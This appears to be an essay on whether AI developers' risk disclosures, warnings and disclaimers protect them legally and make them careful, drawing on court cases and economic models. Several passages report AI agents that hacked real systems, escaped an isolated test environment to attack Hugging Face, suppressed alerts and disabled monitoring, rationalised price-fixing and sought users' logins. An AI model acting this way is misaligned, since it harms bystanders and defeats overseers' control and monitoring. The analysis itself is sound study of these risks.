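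Information about the conditions under which failures occur may therefore help a customer more than a failure rate. Anthropic studied its incidents partly by restarting models from points in the original transcripts and changing the evidence they saw. When it added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. In July the company also said that a prompt clearly stating which systems were off limits would likely have kept Claude from going onto the internet at all. A developer could use these findings to warn customers to tell the agent which systems it may touch, but not to rely on that instruction alone.

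### Forecasting failures that tests haven't shown

Researchers can also learn more from each test. An ordinary test records only whether the model's answer was harmful. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measured how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful answer, even if the answer was nearly always safe. A prompt with a one in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful answer and a prompt with a one in a billion chance will both usually pass a single test, but the first is much more worrying.

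Much of the risk comes from the few most dangerous prompts, and a larger sample will include more extreme ones. Jones and colleagues found that the highest risk in a sample rises fairly regularly as the sample grows. They converted each prompt's probability p of causing a failure into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share that exceed a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extends it, so a developer who has tested 1,000 prompts can estimate how dangerous the worst of 100,000 will be.

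In the main experiments, an AI model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used small samples of these prompts to forecast the results for much larger samples. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure for the worst prompt. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates matter most here because they give developers false confidence.

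In another experiment, closer to the case of the AI agent, Jones and colleagues asked Claude multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business uses to adapt a model to its own purposes. They then forecast how often a system prompt would lead Claude to choose a misaligned answer when none in the test sample had done so. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 11. Choosing a bad answer to a multiple-choice question is also very different from deleting somebody's records, and the researchers caution that a model may behave differently on more open-ended prompts.

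A tenfold error might be acceptable for deciding which dangers to investigate first, but it is large for a warning or a design decision. If the developer forecasts one failure in five million tasks, the true rate could be one in 500,000 or one in 50 million. With $10 million of damage per failure, the average loss would be $20 a task in the first case and 20 cents in the second. A safeguard costing 50 cents a task would be a bargain at the higher failure rate but a poor investment at the lower one.

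The method has other limits. Jones and colleagues extended their forecasts to samples at most about a thousand times larger than their tests. They assumed that future prompts would resemble the tested ones and that attackers would not adapt. Most of their experiments also relied on calculating the probability of a specific piece of text, which is quick. A ten-hour agent task can go wrong in so many ways that a developer would probably have to run each task many times to measure its risk.

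### What developers publish about severe misbehaviour

Developers' published reports contain fewer numbers than this research might suggest. In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic argued that expected harm from known misalignment was "low". It also considered its models "very unlikely" to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affected their behaviour generally. These judgments concern a model's overall character and catastrophic harm. They don't give a customer a failure rate per task, and harm confined to a single accounting firm could happen many times without changing them.

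The report also candidly lists ways it could be wrong. For example, models might recognise tests more often than the company believes, or misalignment that appears only in certain situations might be harder to find and more harmful than expected. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes some gaps that were already known, including a fault in one of the company's automated filters that it had missed for eleven months.

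System cards describe misbehaviour in more detail. Earlier cards reported that Claude Fable 5 found excuses for price-fixing in a simulated business, and that Claude Mythos Preview searched a computer's processes for users' login details. A careful reader could have learned from these that the models sometimes rationalised misconduct and acted recklessly. The cards did not show how far a model would go, because Anthropic did not know. It wrote in September that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present."

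The company's understanding of the failure also changed quickly. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, and was encouraged that its newest model had stopped after realising that its target was real. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as a simulation. When it reran the newest model from points in the transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so it may originally have stopped by luck.

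Outside reviewers have found it difficult to confirm the company's ratings. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed with an earlier report that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. But METR would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Part of the safety evidence therefore came from public use, and a developer writing a warning for the day of release does not yet have that evidence.

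*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's view of Anthropic's August report. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Reassurance based mainly on limited capabilities will weaken as models improve.

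The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. But examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a customer who read the whole public report would have formed too favourable an impression. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but raised the possibility that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

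Some of this uncertainty comes from a lack of settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Companies also don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could clearly prove or disprove. Some laws now require developers to publish safety information, but they can't make up for the lack of measurement methods.

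### What companies disclosed before 1,901 incidents

If companies could foresee the harms their AI causes, we would expect their earlier disclosures to mention them. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues tested this in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), using the filings that American securities law requires. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had supplied or used the AI systems involved. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the incident.

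The researchers sorted incidents and disclosures into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security weaknesses, and checked whether the company had disclosed the type of risk involved in each incident. The company had done so before the incident in 44.8% of cases and only afterwards in another 5.2%. In the other half, it did not disclose that type of risk before or after the incident.

Filings disclosed the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, which include errors and security breaches, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. For instance, Alphabet had disclosed the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

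This doesn't prove that companies failed to foresee half of the harms. Securities law requires them to disclose what matters to investors, and a company may know about a danger to outsiders but not expect it to cost the company anything. The filings also aren't warnings to users. Allmendinger and colleagues used AI models to classify the incidents and disclosures, though the models' classifications closely matched a human's on samples of 100.

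The agent's rare failures belong to the system failures group, which had the 67% figure. But that figure measures whether companies disclosed a type of risk, which is much easier than giving a useful warning. Almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Companies also rarely became more specific after an incident. Only 1% of incidents led to a revision that addressed the particular incident, and the companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of incidents.

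### Dangers that nobody could have known

American law does not usually require a maker to warn of a danger that nobody could have discovered. Under comment j to section 402A of the Second Restatement of Torts, a seller must warn if it knows of a danger or should know of it through "reasonable, developed human skill and foresight". The Third Restatement also limits the duty to foreseeable risks.

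New Jersey briefly took a stricter approach. In Beshada v. Johns-Manville (1982), its supreme court ruled that asbestos companies could be liable for failing to warn of dangers even if nobody knew of them at the time. The court reasoned that companies could spread the cost among their customers, and that liability would encourage them to invest in safety research. Two years later, in Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories, a case about an antibiotic that had turned a girl's teeth grey, the same court confined Beshada to its own circumstances. It did, however, require the maker to prove that the information had not been available. The California Supreme Court also accepted the defence in Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas (1991), where the question was what the best scientific knowledge of the time could have revealed. (European law has a comparable defence for undiscoverable defects.)

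A maker cannot gain this defence by choosing not to look for risks. Judge Wisdom held in *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973) that a manufacturer must have the knowledge of an expert, keep up with research and test its products. The Third Restatement similarly treats a seller as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have shown.

Reasonable testing could well include reading records that the developer already has, though it probably doesn't require 30 million ten-hour tests. Anthropic began reviewing records of its hacking exercises on 23 July 2026 and had identified three incidents by the next day. The earliest of the three dated from April, and a fourth, found later, dated from January. If a customer's agent had caused similar harm in June, the company would have struggled to argue that the danger was unknowable. Courts may also come to expect developers to use forecasting methods. Eight of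 the ten people who wrote the paper by Jones and colleagues worked at Anthropic, so a leading developer could not easily claim that it had never heard of these methods.

The defence is also weak for most rare AI failures, because developers often know that a kind of failure can happen without knowing when it will. Courts generally ask whether a maker could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. Anthropic wrote that its incidents were more severe forms of behaviour it had already reported. A developer would have a stronger defence if its model did something that no researcher had seen or predicted and no reasonable test would have exposed.

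### Warning that unknown failures may occur

A general warning such as "this system may fail in ways we have not discovered" would rarely make a legal difference, even though it would be true. A developer usually has no duty to warn of a danger nobody could have known about, so it doesn't need the warning in that case. If the developer knew or should have known of the danger, a court will ask whether the warning conveyed its nature and seriousness, and this one conveys neither.

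General warnings become even less informative when every company gives them. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that companies' disclosures of cybersecurity risk were once associated with later breaches. After regulators issued guidance in 2011, companies began disclosing the risk whether or not they were especially exposed to it, and the association weakened.

A statement about the limits of testing is more useful. Suppose the developer of the AI agent wrote: "We saw no destructive actions in 200,000 test tasks, but in none of them could the agent reach another organisation's systems." Using the rule of three, a customer could work out that the rate of destructive actions inside its own network might still be as high as one in 67,000 tasks. It would also learn that the developer had no evidence about outside systems, and could decide to block the agent's access to them. The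 developer would have warned the customer about a specific gap in testing without ever having seen the failure.

The developer would have to revise the statement as it learned more. Under section 10 of the Third Restatement, a seller may have to warn customers after a sale if it learns of a substantial risk and can reach the people who need to know. Not every state has adopted this rule, but AI developers would find it easier to follow than most manufacturers. A tyre maker, for example, may never find out who bought its tyres. Many of an AI developer's customers have accounts and use the product over the internet, so the developer can often warn them the same day it discovers a dangerous failure.

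## How have courts treated warnings and disclaimers about AI?

Courts have only begun to decide how much an AI company's warnings protect it, and many of their rulings settle less than they seem to. A complaint contains only the plaintiff's allegations. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes those allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. On summary judgment, the judge looks at the evidence and decides whether a jury needs to hear the case. The clearest ruling in favor of a disclaimer came on summary judgment, in a case where the only person who read the false statement did not believe it.

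### False statements about other people

Walters v. OpenAI began when the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT's summary included a false accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 the trial court ruled for the company.

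In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) gives the court's three independent reasons for ruling for OpenAI. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he could not recover damages. The warnings and Riehl's own experience supported the first reason. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman explains that Riehl knew ChatGPT could invent things and had seen several disclaimers. Riehl also knew that the model's information stopped at a date before the lawsuit began, and within 90 minutes he knew that the accusation was false.

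The warnings also helped OpenAI on the question of fault. As a public figure, Walters had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made industry-leading efforts to avoid such errors and to warn users about them, and Walters offered no evidence in reply.

Warnings to Riehl helped defeat Walters's claim, even though Walters himself never received one, because defamation harms a person through what other people believe. If Riehl doubted the accusation, Walters's reputation was safe. Most of the harm that an AI agent can do to a bystander doesn't depend on what anyone believes. For example, the accounting firm's records are gone whether or not the developer's customer trusted the agent.

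Riehl was also close to an ideal reader from OpenAI's point of view. Goldman points out that if disclaimers alone could defeat a defamation claim, bringing these cases would be pointless. Tedone doubts that courts will keep giving disclaimers so much weight as people come to trust AI and use it at work. Her doubt is consistent with the experiment by Kıyak and colleagues, in which ChatGPT's standard notice made no significant difference.

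Google relied on Walters in a Delaware case, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), but Judge Adams denied its motion to dismiss on 24 July. Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, alleges that Google's AI tools falsely described him as a criminal and a sexual abuser. He is suing over 22 statements from August to October 2025. Google argued that its warnings ruled out malice and meant no reasonable person would rely on the statements. The court in Walters knew what one reader had seen, but Starbuck's complaint did not mention any disclaimer and Google had not supplied one as an exhibit, so Judge Adams could not tell what the disclaimer said, how prominent it was, or whether the people who read the statements had seen it.

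The two cases also differ in what the company knew, which matters because a disclaimer that AI can make mistakes is a poor answer to someone who has already reported the mistake. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular output would probably be false. Starbuck says he complained publicly to Google in December 2023, after which an employee corresponded with him. He also says Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, just before the first of the 22 statements. Judge Adams thought these letters might help prove that Google knew about the problem and did nothing.

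The ruling means only that Starbuck could win, which is all Delaware law requires at this stage. The judge applied that test generously. For instance, Starbuck relies on output from Google's AI for his allegation that 2,843,917 users had received falsehoods about him. Google objected that the number came from the same AI he calls unreliable, but the judge let the allegation stand until the parties could gather evidence.

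LG München I (2026), a regional court in Germany, went further in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The overviews had linked two Munich publishing companies to subscription scams, and on 28 May the court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims. Under German law, a search engine is normally liable for other people's pages only after somebody reports a clear violation, but the court treated the overview as Google's own statement because it combined several pages into claims that none of them contained.

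Google argued that sensible users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a speaker usually remains liable for a false statement even if the reader could have disproved it with research. The overview was complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to check. The court added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to read every linked page. This is a strong point against many AI disclaimers, because a company that sells a product as a way to save time cannot easily blame users for not checking its output.

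In the Google case, the court found no notice of unreliability in the AI overview, so a prominent notice might have made some difference. Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026) is therefore not quite accurate in reporting that the court found a disclaimer insufficient. Google has said it will appeal, and the order is temporary and awards no damages. But Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, lists three other German courts that have recently reached similar conclusions under different laws. One of those cases can go to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil disputes.

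### Correct information on another page

A company may also argue that the user could have found the correct information elsewhere on its website. Air Canada argued this after its chatbot misled Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022. The chatbot said that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite policy. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied on time, but the airline's staff refused the claim.

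In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation through its chatbot. Rivers understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its site, and he saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

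Negligent misrepresentation requires the customer to have relied on the statement reasonably, so a clear warning beside the chatbot's answer might have changed the result, but Rivers did not have to consider one. Air Canada also claimed that its contract terms protected it but never produced them, so Rivers did not decide whether such terms could have protected it. The decision comes from a small claims tribunal and concerns a deployer, not the developer of a model. Still, Rivers and the Georgia court asked much the same question: whether the person had good reason to believe the AI. Only Riehl had reasons to doubt it.

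That comparison offers little support to a developer that discloses a rare failure only in its system card. The card may be accurate and public, but Moffatt could also have read the page about bereavement travel, and the tribunal still held Air Canada liable.

### Injured users

When a user is physically hurt, the plaintiff usually claims both that the product was badly designed and that the company failed to warn. A good warning directly counters the second claim but often only partly counters the first, as comment l of the Third Restatement makes clear.

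In Garcia v. Character Technologies, Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct When Role-Playing Chatbots Allegedly Harm Minors* lists claims for defective design and failure to warn, each brought under both product liability and negligence. Garcia alleged that the company designed the app to manipulate users and that the chatbot "misrepresents itself as a real person", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. If that is true, the chatbot's own messages would have contradicted a notice saying that the characters were not real.

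In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss the product claims. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* explains that she treated the app as a product where the alleged defect lay in its design, but not where it lay in the ideas or expressions within the app. A plaintiff could therefore challenge the lack of an age check, for example, but not an opinion that a character expressed. The failure-to-warn claim also went forward, as Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* notes. The ruling removed one obstacle for people injured by AI, at least in that court. It did not establish that the app was defective or that its warnings were inadequate, and no jury will decide either point because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

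In Raine v. OpenAI, the company has openly relied on its terms of use. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued in San Francisco in 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. According to Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents' complaint alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to encourage emotional reliance, knew this would endanger minors, and had the technical ability to detect and interrupt such a crisis but did not use it. These allegations are mainly about design, but the suit also claims that OpenAI failed to warn.

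In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI denied responsibility for the suicide of Raine, a teenager. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that the company pointed to its usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT directed Raine to sources of help more than 100 times, and that he got around its safety measures by disguising his intentions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was accusing Raine of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025). These are the parties' arguments, not findings by the court.

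The argument from the terms of use seems weak. A rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm does not warn users that long conversations may make a crisis worse, and a teenager in severe distress is especially unlikely to be guided by a usage policy. The rule also shows that OpenAI expected some users to do this, whereas a defence based on misuse is strongest when the maker could not have foreseen the misuse. The tyre maker lost to Roberto Martinez even though he did what a label warned against.

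The 100 referrals are a better argument for OpenAI than a line of small print because, if its account is right, Raine received repeated, specific messages at the moments when they mattered. But the referrals could also hurt the company's defence against the design claim. They would suggest that the system repeatedly detected signs of danger, and a jury might ask why it then continued the conversation. OpenAI would presumably answer that Raine had hidden how serious the danger was.

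State governments have also sued on behalf of users. Florida was the first, suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The suit makes ten claims, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*: four of deceiving consumers or treating them unfairly, two of product liability, two of negligence, one of fraudulent misrepresentation and one of public nuisance. The largest group therefore concerns how OpenAI treated consumers, not only the product's safety. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings and marketed ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks, according to Fortune (2026).

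OpenAI can reply that it did not conceal the risks, because it publishes system cards and other safety reports. The success of this defense may depend on who would have read them, since consumer protection law generally looks at the impression a company's statements leave on a reasonable consumer. A technical report written for specialists might not correct the impression left by an advertisement that millions of people saw.

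### Injured bystanders

The strongest evidence of how a jury treats a warning that never reached the victim comes from a car crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

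In Benavides v. Tesla, Tesla had told drivers to pay attention and keep their hands on the wheel, and its manual said the steering feature was for highways and limited-access roads. The driver, McGee, was plainly not following these instructions. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have designed the system so that drivers could not use it on unsuitable roads or without watching the road, and that its warnings were inadequate. The design and failure-to-warn claims both went to the jury.

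In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It put the total losses at about $129 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla's share of those losses was $19.5 million in compensatory damages for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and that the verdict also included $200 million in punitive damages.

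McGee's fault as the driver reduced the compensation Tesla owed but did not eliminate it. The warnings may have helped Tesla by making McGee look more careless, although juries do not explain how they divide fault. McGee's share of the losses comes to about $86 million, far more than an ordinary driver could pay. Even if a court is right to blame a warned user for most of an accident, the injured bystander may never collect most of the money.

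The jury also heard about Elon Musk's public claims for Autopilot. Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's argument that this evidence was unfair, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Courts would probably treat an AI developer the same way. If its salespeople say that customers can leave an agent to work unattended, a jury may give little weight to instructions in the manual to watch it.

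Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit is pending. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) says the verdict would expand product liability by requiring car makers to adopt features that are not industry standard. The concern is reasonable, because a jury can always imagine one more safety feature after an accident. But if manufacturers only had to match their competitors, a whole industry could avoid making an affordable improvement.

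Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, that limit would be about $128 million. Florida Attorney General Uthmeier filed his state's brief five weeks after suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's dangers.

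Another bystander case is at a much earlier stage. A woman suing as Doe alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who was stalking her. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that she is suing over ChatGPT's design and the lack of a warning, and for negligence and violations of California's Unfair Competition Law. Doe says she reported the man to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not follow up or restrict his account. Police later arrested him, and he faced four felony charges.

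In this case the bystander herself gave the warning. She alleges that OpenAI knew about a danger to a specific person and could have acted. She does not say that she misunderstood what ChatGPT could do, so a general disclaimer addressed to users would do little to answer her claim. The accounting firm could make a similar argument if an earlier victim had told the developer about the same failure.

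### The Hugging Face attack

California's case against OpenAI concerns harm to a bystander, Hugging Face, a company whose platform lets people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. AI agents running on those models escaped and broke into Hugging Face. California alleges that about 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents were apparently seeking the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets.

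OpenAI does not deny the attack. In a report of 26 August, it acknowledged that the models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and had compromised parts of its own research systems and Hugging Face's. The parties dispute whether OpenAI should have prevented this and whether it had told the truth about its precautions. Because the attack came from OpenAI's own tests, the company cannot rely on a customer's acceptance of its terms of use or blame a user for ignoring a notice.

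California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. Neither ground requires the state to prove that an AI model is a product, or that a better warning would have changed anybody's decision. California therefore avoids two of the hardest problems that the accounting firm would face in a product liability case.

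The state wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, and it wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, to each pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it could count differently, for instance by treating each misleading statement as a violation. The orders to change its practices probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

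In its complaint, California alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the state also alleges that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures are right, OpenAI had publicly disclosed at most a third of them. The figures don't show how serious the incidents were or how many tests OpenAI ran, and California alleges that the company has refused to provide detailed information about the incidents.

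OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also described "an extensive and transparent effort" since the incident, including detailed technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His point about other laboratories has some truth, since Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during security exercises. It could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, much as expert evidence about industry-leading efforts helped it against Walters, but it would not show that OpenAI's statements about those precautions were accurate.

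### Risk statements as evidence against the developer

California's complaint uses OpenAI's earlier statements about risk as evidence that the company foresaw the danger and was careless. It says that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew that its models could behave unpredictably and destructively. The complaint therefore calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" when the company tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

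The complaint then contrasts those warnings with OpenAI's assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. California alleges that these assurances misled customers and the public, because OpenAI did not follow its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. This allegation is consistent with the state's use of the warnings, which it treats as true.

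This makes it difficult for OpenAI to argue that it misled nobody because it had described the risk of AI cyberattacks for years, since the alleged deception concerns how well it had contained that risk. Readers also depend more on what a company tells them about its safeguards when the danger it describes is more alarming.

Walters shows why the first use may not be enough. The plaintiff argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would sometimes invent things. The Georgia court rejected this argument because it would make AI developers liable for every error, however careful they were. The decision does not bind a California court and it concerned defamation, but its reasoning is persuasive more broadly. Any honest developer knows that its models sometimes fail, so if that knowledge alone proved carelessness, publishing a warning would help prove the developer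 negligent.

OpenAI's general warnings, including a decade-old one about cyberattacks, show only that it understood the broad danger, so California needs to show more. California alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. It also alleges that OpenAI removed protections during testing that it builds into its released models, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. If California can prove these points, they would show what OpenAI could have noticed and done at the time.

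The date of a disclosure also affects what it can prove. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta also cited a November research report which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Both appeared after the July attack, so they do not by themselves show what OpenAI knew when it ran the tests. They are better evidence that the danger is continuing, which could support California's request for court orders.

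A developer that publishes less also takes on legal risk. Florida accuses OpenAI of concealing dangers, and California alleges, among other things, that the company told the public about only 27 of its losses of control.

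## Would disclosure alone make developers careful enough?

Lawsuits are slow and expensive. If publishing a risk led buyers to demand safer AI, developers would have a reason to be careful even if no court held them liable. Economists expect this only when buyers understand the risk and bear most of the harm, and rare AI failures may meet neither condition.

### How informed buyers make a seller careful

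Buyers who know that a product may injure them will count the average injury as part of what the product costs. Economists call the total the full price:

P = p + s + rL

Here p is the cost of making the product, s is what the seller spends on safety, r is the chance of an injury, and L is the loss if one happens. Raising s lowers r. If an extra 50 cents spent on safety cuts the average loss rL by $1, the seller can charge 50 cents more and still offer buyers a better deal. Competition therefore pushes sellers to add precautions as long as each one saves more than it costs.

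In this model, liability doesn't affect safety. A seller that has to pay for injuries raises its price by rL, but buyers no longer bear that loss, so the full price stays the same. The economists Koichi Hamada, Steven Shavell, A. Mitchell Polinsky and William Rogerson developed versions of this argument in the 1970s and 1980s, and also studied what happens when buyers misjudge the risk.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, apply the argument to real markets. Informed buyers, for example, would gladly pay for a $25 chainsaw guard that prevents $100 of accident losses. Polinsky and Shavell accept that real buyers are less well informed, but they think publicity and safety regulation already do much to make widely sold products safe. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982, and Audi's sales fell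 by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated by themselves. Product liability is also expensive, because the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the case for product liability is weak for many widely sold products.

Their examples show that buyers react to alarming news, but not that buyers judge risks accurately. According to a newspaper report they cite on the Audi scare, a government study attributed the problem to the drivers. They also acknowledge that buyers react less when harm is infrequent, hard to trace or concealed, which describes many rare AI failures.

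In their reply, *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) object that Polinsky and Shavell treat a lack of firm evidence as evidence against liability, although researchers had done only a few rough studies. One found that liability sometimes brought car safety improvements sooner. Another, based on interviews with executives at large firms, found that liability influenced product design more than regulation or reputation did, but often gave designers no clear direction.

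Goldberg and Zipursky also point out that buyers may learn of a danger too late. Defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall. Lawsuits are one way such dangers become public, so buyers would know less without them. This point seems especially strong for AI, where outsiders know little about what happens inside a developer. California's complaint against OpenAI, for instance, alleges about three times as many losses of control as the company had disclosed.

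### When strangers bear most of the harm

The two sides disagree much less about bystanders. Polinsky and Shavell themselves think the case for liability is stronger when a company injures people who are not its customers. A pizza parlour will lose business if its pizzas poison people, but probably not if its delivery drivers hit pedestrians. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion in the quarter of the Exxon Valdez oil spill to $23.6 billion in the next.

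Suppose an AI agent has a one in ten million chance of failing in each use, and a failure costs $20 million. The expected harm is $2 per use. Users bear a tenth of that harm, and strangers such as the accounting firm bear the rest. A safeguard costing 50 cents per use would halve the risk, reducing the expected harm by $1. The safeguard is worth having, but the developer will add the safeguard only if it can recover the 50 cents by charging users more or avoiding liability.

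| Situation | What the safeguard is worth to the developer, per use | Does the developer add it? |
|---|---|---|
| No liability, and informed users bear all the harm | $1.00 | Yes |
| No liability, and informed users bear a tenth of the harm | $0.10 | No |
| The same, but users think the failure is five times rarer than it is | $0.02 | No |
| Liability for all the harm, and the developer can pay | $1.00 | Yes |
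| Liability for all the harm, but the developer has only $5 million to lose | $0.25 | No |

In the second row, the developer has told users everything and they have understood it perfectly. They still won't pay 50 cents for the safeguard, because it saves them only 10 cents and most of the benefit goes to people who have no part in the sale. Disclosure alone would work here only if users bore at least half of the harm.

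People often underestimate a risk after a long run of safe experience, and users who do so will pay even less. Disclosure can then fail even when users bear all the harm. If they thought the failure was five times rarer than it is, they would pay only 20 cents.

Without liability, people may also use the agent too much. Someone who gains $1 from a use, after paying for it, will go ahead even though that use costs strangers $1.80 on average. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would add the safeguard and raise its price by about $1.50 per use to cover the safeguard and the remaining risk. This person would stop using the agent, while people who gain more than the increase would continue.

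Disclosure could work better if the law made customers pay for the harm their agents do to strangers. An informed customer would then count the whole $2 and pay up to $1 for the safeguard, so the developer would add it even if it faced no liability itself. But this works only if customers understand the risk and can afford a $20 million judgment. Courts would also have to hold customers liable even when they had used the agent carefully, which negligence law does not do.

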